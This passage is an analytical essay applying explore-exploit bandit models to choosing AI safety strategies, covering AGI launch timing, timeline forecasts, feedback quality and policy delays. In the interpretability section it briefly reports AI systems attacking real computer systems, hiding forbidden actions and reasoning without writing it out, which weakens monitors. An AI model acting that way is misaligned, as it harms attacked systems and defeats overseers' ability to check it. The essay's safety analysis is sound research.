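If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. At that level, waiting another year would lower the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before they could benefit from a successful launch, so the two effects cancel. The next table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
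|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and doesn't need to last long if progress is very fast.

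The threshold stays the same over time because the death rate is constant, as in the earlier problems with a constant chance of ending. A shorter life expectancy changes the threshold. If people had 20 years left on average instead of 40, the wait before launch, starting from a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, would drop from 9.4 years to 4.3. Bostrom therefore argues that old and seriously ill people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people.

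Caring less about the distant future has the opposite effect and lengthens the wait. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait in the same example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little while the risk of dying soon still counts almost in full. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

These results depend heavily on whose interests count. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the same kind of threshold but considers humanity's survival. In one example, the risk of deployment also falls by 10% a year, while the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Putting those numbers into Bostrom's formula, and assuming no background risk after launch, gives a threshold of about 1% instead of 19%. As Binder notes, people concerned mainly with their own survival will accept larger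 risks. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

In the simple version, nobody learns during the wait because the risk falls on a known schedule. Bostrom's paper also has a version with safety tests, which is closer to the bandit problems. When AGI first becomes available, the launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

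By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Waiting is now partly exploration, because test results change the estimate. Bostrom uses a computer to work backwards from the end and find whether to launch or wait at each moment, for each set of beliefs. The best policy launches early after repeated passes and waits longer after failures.

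Bostrom also assumes that safety work will be most productive just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes to reach AGI sooner than planned. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present it as a policy recommendation, because a badly designed pause could move development to less careful places or become a permanent ban.

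### How long is the horizon?

All these calculations except Bostrom's simplest model require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the forecasts of late 2026 differ widely. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, another founder, said in November 2026 that the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

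Others expect to wait much longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047.

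The next table converts these dates into quarters from January 2027 and applies Feynman's rule as if each date were a firm deadline.

| Forecast | Quarters left | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, before 2028 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Hassabis, late 2028 to late 2029 | 7–11 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Erdil, 2040 | 52 | 0.88 |
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Experts, 2050 | 92 | 0.91 |

A team that accepts the shortest forecast should take any agenda in the best third, while one that accepts the longest should wait for an agenda in the best tenth. The difference between 2040 and 2050 hardly matters. The forecasts differ partly because of their definitions, since minimal AGI is much easier to achieve than outperforming top professionals in every such occupation.

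Recent experience gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have done well if stretched to between six and 18 months. However, forecasters who did well over 18 months may not be accurate over ten years, and a group that underestimated recent progress could still be right about a distant milestone.

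### Which timeline to plan for

With forecasts this far apart, people also disagree about which date should guide their work. In one planning exercise, people write down the probability of AGI in each of several years, the best plan for each year, and how much that plan would reduce the risk. They then follow the plan with the largest product of probability and risk reduction. A critic pointed out that the chosen plan also affects what people learn, because someone who acts as though the date were certain has no reason to gather evidence about it.

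A common argument for doing the work suited to short timelines first is that it keeps more options open. If AGI turns out to be far away, people can switch to slower strategies later, but if it turns out to be close, they cannot go back and do the urgent work.

The restaurant model supports this argument under some conditions. Suppose the team with an agenda worth 0.75 thinks 2, 6 and 20 quarters are equally likely, and will learn that a date was wrong only after it passes. The team plans to try one new agenda at some point and then settle on the better of the two.

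| When the team tries the new agenda | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Now | 0.010 |
| In the third quarter, if there is one | 0.042 |
| In the seventh quarter, if there is one | 0.052 |

Like the restaurant visitor with an uncertain job, the team does best by staying with what it has until both early dates have passed.

The advantage of waiting depends on how quickly the new agenda produces results. If results take an extra ten quarters to arrive and the horizon turns out to be 20 quarters, starting now leaves nine quarters to use them, while starting in the seventh quarter leaves three. Movement building and some international agreements may be slow in this way.

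*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, makes the related point that postponing work aimed at long timelines sometimes has drawbacks. The note compares how much good a person could do, which it calls leverage, in three scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

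Two familiar arguments favour 2027. Fewer people would be working on the problem by then, so each would contribute more, and the risk that AI takes control from humanity is probably higher. But a later date gives the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, because the benefit is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

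Two people separately estimated that value by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. For 2027, the first person's estimate was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21.

| AI research automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
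|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimates are highest for 2035. A very early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. By these estimates, someone has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% to 54% more than in the 2035 scenario. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would have to reduce the risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 to justify planning for it.

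Forethought considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the first test. It favours dates closer to 2035 for funders, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. It tentatively favours dates around 2045 for work on improving a future without a takeover, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that case. The estimates are fragile, since both people who made them said they could have ranked the 2027 scenario first on a different day.

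Much of the disagreement is therefore about who is choosing and how soon their work produces results. The option-value argument is strongest for people who can contribute now and change direction later, the same people Forethought would direct towards the earlier dates.

### An interpretability team changes course

In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, described a change that looks like a response to a short horizon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of these networks fully. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

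If the team expected to have only eighteen months, or six quarters, it would have good reason to drop a project that might take many years. But Lindsey's reasons would also matter on a long timeline. AI systems had already attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the AI systems had been "thinking". Newer models were also better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write.

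Tractability also mattered, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

In bandit terms, the old arm had paid less than expected over many pulls, and the payoff of another had risen because the world had changed. Either would justify a switch even with the same number of rounds left. Psychologists can test the effect of the horizon in the Horizon Task by repeating a choice with a longer one, but nobody can do this with the team's decision. The team also kept exploring, since it took up new ways of describing how models think.

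Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to AGI going well, and it chooses among them partly by what its members are best placed to do. Both teams had studied similar systems with similar methods, so shared evidence about what works may have led them to the same conclusion, regardless of how much time they thought was left.

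## Which assumptions fail when the arms are AI safety strategies?

Under Feynman's rule, a team whose research agenda is worth 0.75 a quarter needs nine quarters to make up the expected loss from trying a new one. The calculation treats agendas like restaurants, but they differ in ways that can make exploring more or less worthwhile.

A team can also explore without starting anything new, by deliberating about its strategy. If a one-week review uses up a thirteenth of a quarter's work, or 0.058, recognises half of the new agendas that are better than the current one, and never recommends a worse one, it makes up for the lost work in four quarters. The review is still exploration, because it takes time away from productive work and is useful only if it changes what the team does, but it uses up much less work than a full trial.

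### Nobody sees how much risk a strategy removes

Bandit models assume that the player observes the reward, even if the observations are noisy. In AI safety the reward is a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly, so people rely on papers, benchmark scores and colleagues' opinions instead. Collecting more of these signals averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a signal that measures the wrong thing.

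Experts' opinions are a weak signal too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had an AI model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements in which they were strongly confident.

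The final test uses only 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues report 77% human agreement on these pairs. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Both figures measure agreement with other researchers, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have reduced risk. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, so more time might have improved their judgement. More time would fix the disagreements that came from misreading a proposal, but it might not fix those that came from different views about whether a technique would work.

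Weak feedback can make a trial useless. Imagine that a quarter's work on a new agenda ends in a verdict on whether it beats the current one, and that the verdict is right with probability q. If the current agenda is worth b, acting on the verdict improves each later quarter by an average of

q(1 − b)²/2 − (1 − q)b²/2.

The first term is the benefit of switching when the new agenda is better, and the second is the loss from switching by mistake. The next table uses the two percentages from *TASTE* to show how many quarters a team needs, including the one it spends on the trial.

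| Value of current agenda | Verdict always right | Right 77% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 3 | 201 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.75 | 9 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

An agenda worth 0.75 is better than three-quarters of the alternatives. Unless the verdict is right more than 90% of the time, the team would lose more from mistaken switches than it gained from good ones, so it should ignore the result however long the horizon. The table is somewhat too pessimistic, since real mistakes are more common when two agendas are nearly equal and a wrong choice loses little.

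Weak feedback also affects the team's estimate of its current agenda. If a team believes that its work is worth 0.75 only because colleagues praise it, the true value is probably closer to the average, and the team gives up less than it thinks by trying something else. Weak feedback therefore gives a team less reason to learn by trying things, but it doesn't make keeping the current agenda safe. It also makes better measurement more valuable.

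Even the sign of the payoff may be unknown. Some critics argue that safety research can increase risk by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Research that cuts the risk from 12% to 9% leads the developer to release the system, which raises the risk the world faces from it from zero to 9%. If the developer would have released it anyway, the same research lowers the risk by three percentage points. The researchers may not know which kind of developer they are dealing with.

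Feynman's rule would still work with harmful agendas if people could recognise them. The rule depends only on how an agenda ranks among the alternatives, so it would work just as well if values ran from −1 to 1. But a team that mistakes harm for success will keep doing harmful work. More quarters of the same feedback will not correct the mistake, but thinking through how the work could backfire might.

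A defender of the model can reply that people can improve the feedback. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, aims to turn the conceptual problems of alignment into measurable tasks. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth). When the agents worked with three to five benchmarks per failure, their methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements did not carry over when the agents worked with a single benchmark.

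So several imperfect measures can be much better than one. This reply is strongest for failures that researchers already know how to test for. Chen and colleagues contrast these with harder problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

### Most of the value may come from one period

The restaurant visitor adds up the value of every meal. In AI safety, most of the value might instead depend on what people do in a critical period, such as the months when AI takes over AI research. Earlier work would then mainly be preparation, and the problem would resemble one where only the final choice counts.

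A team with six quarters left and an agenda worth 0.75 should not explore if all quarters count equally. It should try at least one new agenda if the last quarter counts for more than four times as much as each earlier one. If only the last quarter counts, it should try a new agenda in each of the first five and then use the best one it has, which raises the expected value of its work in the last quarter from 0.75 to 0.86.

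AI labour is one reason the last quarter could count for that much. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can use as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without the cost of finding and hiring people. A team could then do far more research in a few months than in all the years before, and would benefit greatly from knowing which research to assign.

However, Forethought expects there to be little time to use such labour if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, because superintelligence could follow soon after. A slower transition is more likely if automation comes later. The critical period may therefore give people less reason to explore when the horizon is shortest.

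The assumption that rewards add up is also more reasonable than it first appears, because research accumulates. If a team develops a good monitoring tool in the first quarter, people can still use it in the sixth. A team that tries five agendas in five quarters may reach the critical period with a good idea of what works, but no finished tools and only three months' experience of its chosen agenda. The more a team's final performance depends on accumulated work, the closer its problem is to the original one, in which rewards add up.

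### AI systems change while researchers study them

A restaurant's quality never changes in Feynman's problem, but AI companies keep replacing the systems that safety researchers study. A finding about one system may not apply to the next.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a newly discovered agenda permanently loses its advantage over the old one. The expected number of later quarters in which the discovery is useful is then at most nine, however long the horizon. A team whose current agenda is worth 0.75 would need 22 quarters left to justify a trial, instead of the nine it would need without this risk, so a team with five years left should keep its current agenda. If the chance were above one in nine, no horizon would be long enough to justify a trial.

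Some findings carry over to larger systems. Chen and colleagues tested their agents' best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with, and the improvements held. But the original models were small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and the experiment couldn't test what would happen if companies began building AI differently.

Forethought thinks today's approach to building AI may be unusually safe. Models first learn from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values before later training shapes how they behave. It might be much harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned from scratch by playing strategy games. If superintelligence comes soon, it is more likely to come from today's approach, so current findings may be more likely to apply to it. A shorter horizon leaves fewer quarters in which to use a discovery,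 but the discovery is more likely to still apply in each of them.

Measurements can become outdated too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores them partly by how long the tasks they're given take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

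Newer systems can also provide better evidence, which is a reason to wait. Suppose a team has ten quarters left, an agenda worth 0.60 and time for only one trial. If it runs the trial now and the verdict is 77% reliable, it gains 0.08 on average. If it waits a year for a system that would make the verdict certain, it gains 0.30, even though four quarters have passed.

Change therefore tends to delay exploration, and each new generation of systems can make exploring worthwhile again. A team can limit the problem by choosing questions whose answers are likely to still hold for later systems. It can also run trials much shorter than a quarter, which AI is making easier.

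### AI researchers could fit more trials into a month

Feynman's rule depends on the number of rounds, not the number of months. If a team could run four times as many trials in six quarters, it would have 24 rounds instead of six, and its threshold would rise from 0.710 to 0.830. The team with the agenda worth 0.75 should then explore.

Chen and colleagues, for example, ran five agents at once on each failure. In each trial, an agent looked through earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent then tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The best method for each failure came from roughly 150 scored attempts.

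For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was unequal, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so many attempts per idea are affordable.

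These were trials of different methods within one kind of research. They sped up the search for a good way to reduce sycophancy, but they could not be used to judge whether this was a better use of the quarter than, for example, working on regulation. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, and a broader range of ideas was not associated with higher scores. Where feedback is quick and clear, a team may need to explore new directions less than one would expect from the number of rounds.

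*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at METR, estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work on harder tasks with checkable answers. METR calls this length a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon in a bandit problem, the number of choices left.

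The same progress could also bring advanced AI closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

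If capabilities advance twice as fast, six quarters of progress take three quarters. The number of rounds then depends on how much safety trials speed up relative to AI progress.

| Speed of safety trials | Speed of AI progress | Quarters left | Rounds left | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6 | 6 | 0.710 |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 6 | 24 | 0.830 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 3 | 12 | 0.776 |
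| 2 times | 2 times | 3 | 6 | 0.710 |
| Unchanged | 2 times | 3 | 3 | 0.634 |

If a forecast already allows for faster AI progress, shortening the horizon again would count that progress twice. But if AI speeds up safety work and capabilities equally, the team gains no rounds.

Safety work may speed up less. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR employees found none of them useful. Deciding which evaluations to build is closer to choosing a safety strategy than writing code is.

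Even the measured progress may overstate what AI can do in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures companies published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A slow step limits the whole process. Suppose one round of research takes a 13-week quarter, with nine weeks for experiments and four for people to decide what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, a round still takes 4.9 weeks, so the team completes about 2.7 times as many rounds. Even if experiments were instantaneous, it would complete only 3.25 times as many.

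Computing power could later become another slow step. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling in speed at Anthropic rules out the view that computing power already strongly limits the benefit of extra AI labour. A shortage of computing power might limit a safety team with a small computing budget sooner than a large AI company.

### Policy can move the deadline

Nothing the restaurant visitor orders will lengthen the stay. Some AI safety strategies, in contrast, are attempts to gain time.

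The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress is an example. Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of it in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety requirements for the most advanced AI models and emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a later draft would also let a government agency make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The agency could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

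If such a limit made AI progress half as fast as it would otherwise be, a team would have twice as many quarters left. With 12 quarters instead of six, the threshold would rise from 0.710 to 0.776, and the team with an agenda worth 0.75 should then look for something better.

Work on policy is an unusual arm because its reward is more rounds on every arm. A team that produces 0.75 a quarter gives up that much by spending a quarter on policy, and recovers it if the work adds one quarter to the horizon on average. A one in 12 chance of causing a three-year delay would be enough. Few teams have that much influence, but a delay gives every team more time. If 100 equally productive teams would use the extra quarters, a one in 1,200 chance is enough.

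This calculation assumes that people would use the extra time well, so Bostrom's warning about badly designed pauses applies here too. Safety research can also shorten the horizon if it makes AI more useful and attracts investment that speeds up its development.

Timing is also a difficulty. The SAFE AI Act was still only a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's slow start its biggest problem, since most measures would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. A team that expects advanced AI in 18 months would gain nothing from the delayed measures unless advanced AI arrived later than it forecast.

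For most everyday decisions, a team can treat the deadline as given. A choice between two interpretability projects will hardly affect when advanced AI arrives. The team also doesn't have to start exploring just because a law might pass, since it can often wait for the news and explore afterwards, like the visitor whose job may be extended.

### A field has many teams

Feynman's visitor travels alone, while many people work on AI safety at once and can learn from each other. They already spread their efforts widely. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues the research agendas different groups are pursuing. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes a new nonprofit, Sequent, that plans a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

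Suppose ten teams all use an agenda worth 0.75. This quarter, any number of them can each test a different new agenda. From next quarter, all ten will use the best agenda found so far. The next table shows how many teams should test new agendas to produce the highest total value.

| Quarters left, including this one | Teams that should explore |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 |

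A shorter horizon still reduces exploration, but exploration is worthwhile for a field with far less time left than a single team would need. A field with two quarters left should send two explorers, whereas a team working alone would need nine quarters left to make exploring worthwhile.

The teams may not do this on their own. With two quarters left, an explorer gives up 0.25 this quarter and expects to gain only 0.03 itself in the next, while the other nine teams receive most of the benefit. Each team would do better to let another team explore, and if they all think this way, nobody will. A funder who cares about the total can solve the problem by paying some teams to take the loss.

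A field can't use a discovery as easily as the table implies. Anyone can switch to a better restaurant, but a policy adviser cannot become a neural network researcher in three months. If only three of the ten teams, including the explorer, could adopt the new agenda, the field would need four quarters to justify sending one team to explore. Ten teams on the same agenda might also duplicate each other's work. In that case, they should work on different agendas even if the field has nothing left to learn.

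A field can also prepare for several dates at once, because people differ in how soon they can contribute. Even if they agree on the forecast, a secondary-school student can train to help if timelines are long, while someone already at an AI company can work on preparing for short ones.

A field gains less from having many teams if they all rely on the same evidence. Ten groups that read the same papers and attend the same conferences may all abandon an agenda at the same time, in which case their separate decisions provide little more information than one team's.

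### Some mistakes last longer than one round

Some safety strategies can do permanent damage, unlike a bad restaurant, which spoils only one evening. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot take back the copies, and a campaign that turns AI safety into a partisan issue may make later laws harder to pass. Even an ordinary research programme can be hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if outsiders struggle to judge its value.

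Suppose trying a new agenda has a 5% chance of permanently halving the value of all the team's later work. A team with an agenda worth 0.75 would then need 23 quarters left, rather than nine, to justify a trial. Above an 8% chance, the trial would not be worthwhile at any horizon. A longer horizon increases both the value of a discovery and the loss from permanent damage, so more time alone no longer makes a trial worthwhile.

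Checking for danger first can change whether the trial is worth running. With 20 quarters left and a 5% chance of permanent damage, the trial loses 0.03 on average. If a week's deliberation could reveal whether the danger was real, the team would gain about 0.27 on average, because it would go ahead only when the trial was safe.

Checking can be worthwhile even in the last round, because it comes before the choice and can change it. In the standard models, information arrives after the choice, so it has no value when no choices are left. For example, a team with one quarter left might be considering an irreversible step that has a 90% chance of adding 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Taking the step without checking would lose 1.1 on average. A week-long check that always gives the right answer would turn this into an average gain of 0.84.

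The check has to be reasonably reliable. If it is right 77% of the time in both safe and dangerous cases, the average gain falls to about 0.18. If it is right 60% of the time, acting on it would lose 0.32 on average, and the team should not take the step. Weak feedback therefore limits both what a team can achieve by deliberating before a decision and what it can learn afterwards.

Launching superintelligence is the clearest case of a decision that people may be unable to reverse. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient cannot treat the operation as one trial among many, and has good reason to look for a more skilful surgeon. But the patient can die while waiting, and an AI safety team can miss its chance to influence a law or a company while it deliberates.

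The bandit model fits reversible choices best, and many choices in AI safety are reversible. A team can usually drop a research agenda after a quarter and lose little more than the time. Bostrom also acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, which could leave room to correct some mistakes.

The following table summarises how each difference changes the amount of exploration that Feynman's rule would recommend.

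| Assumption | What may differ in AI safety | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser sees the payoff | Only indirect signs of reduced risk; even the sign may be unknown | Less learning by trial; more value in better measurement and deliberation |
| Rewards add up | One critical period may matter most | More before that period |
| Options stay the same | Findings expire and evidence improves | Less now, more when systems change |
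| Rounds track calendar time | AI speeds up both safety trials and AI progress | More only if safety trials speed up by a larger factor |
| The end is fixed | Policy may delay it | More once a delay is likely |
| One player chooses | Many teams share what they learn | More across the field, though each team has an incentive to explore too little |
| A mistake costs one round | Some damage is permanent | Less trial and error; more checking first, even in the last round |
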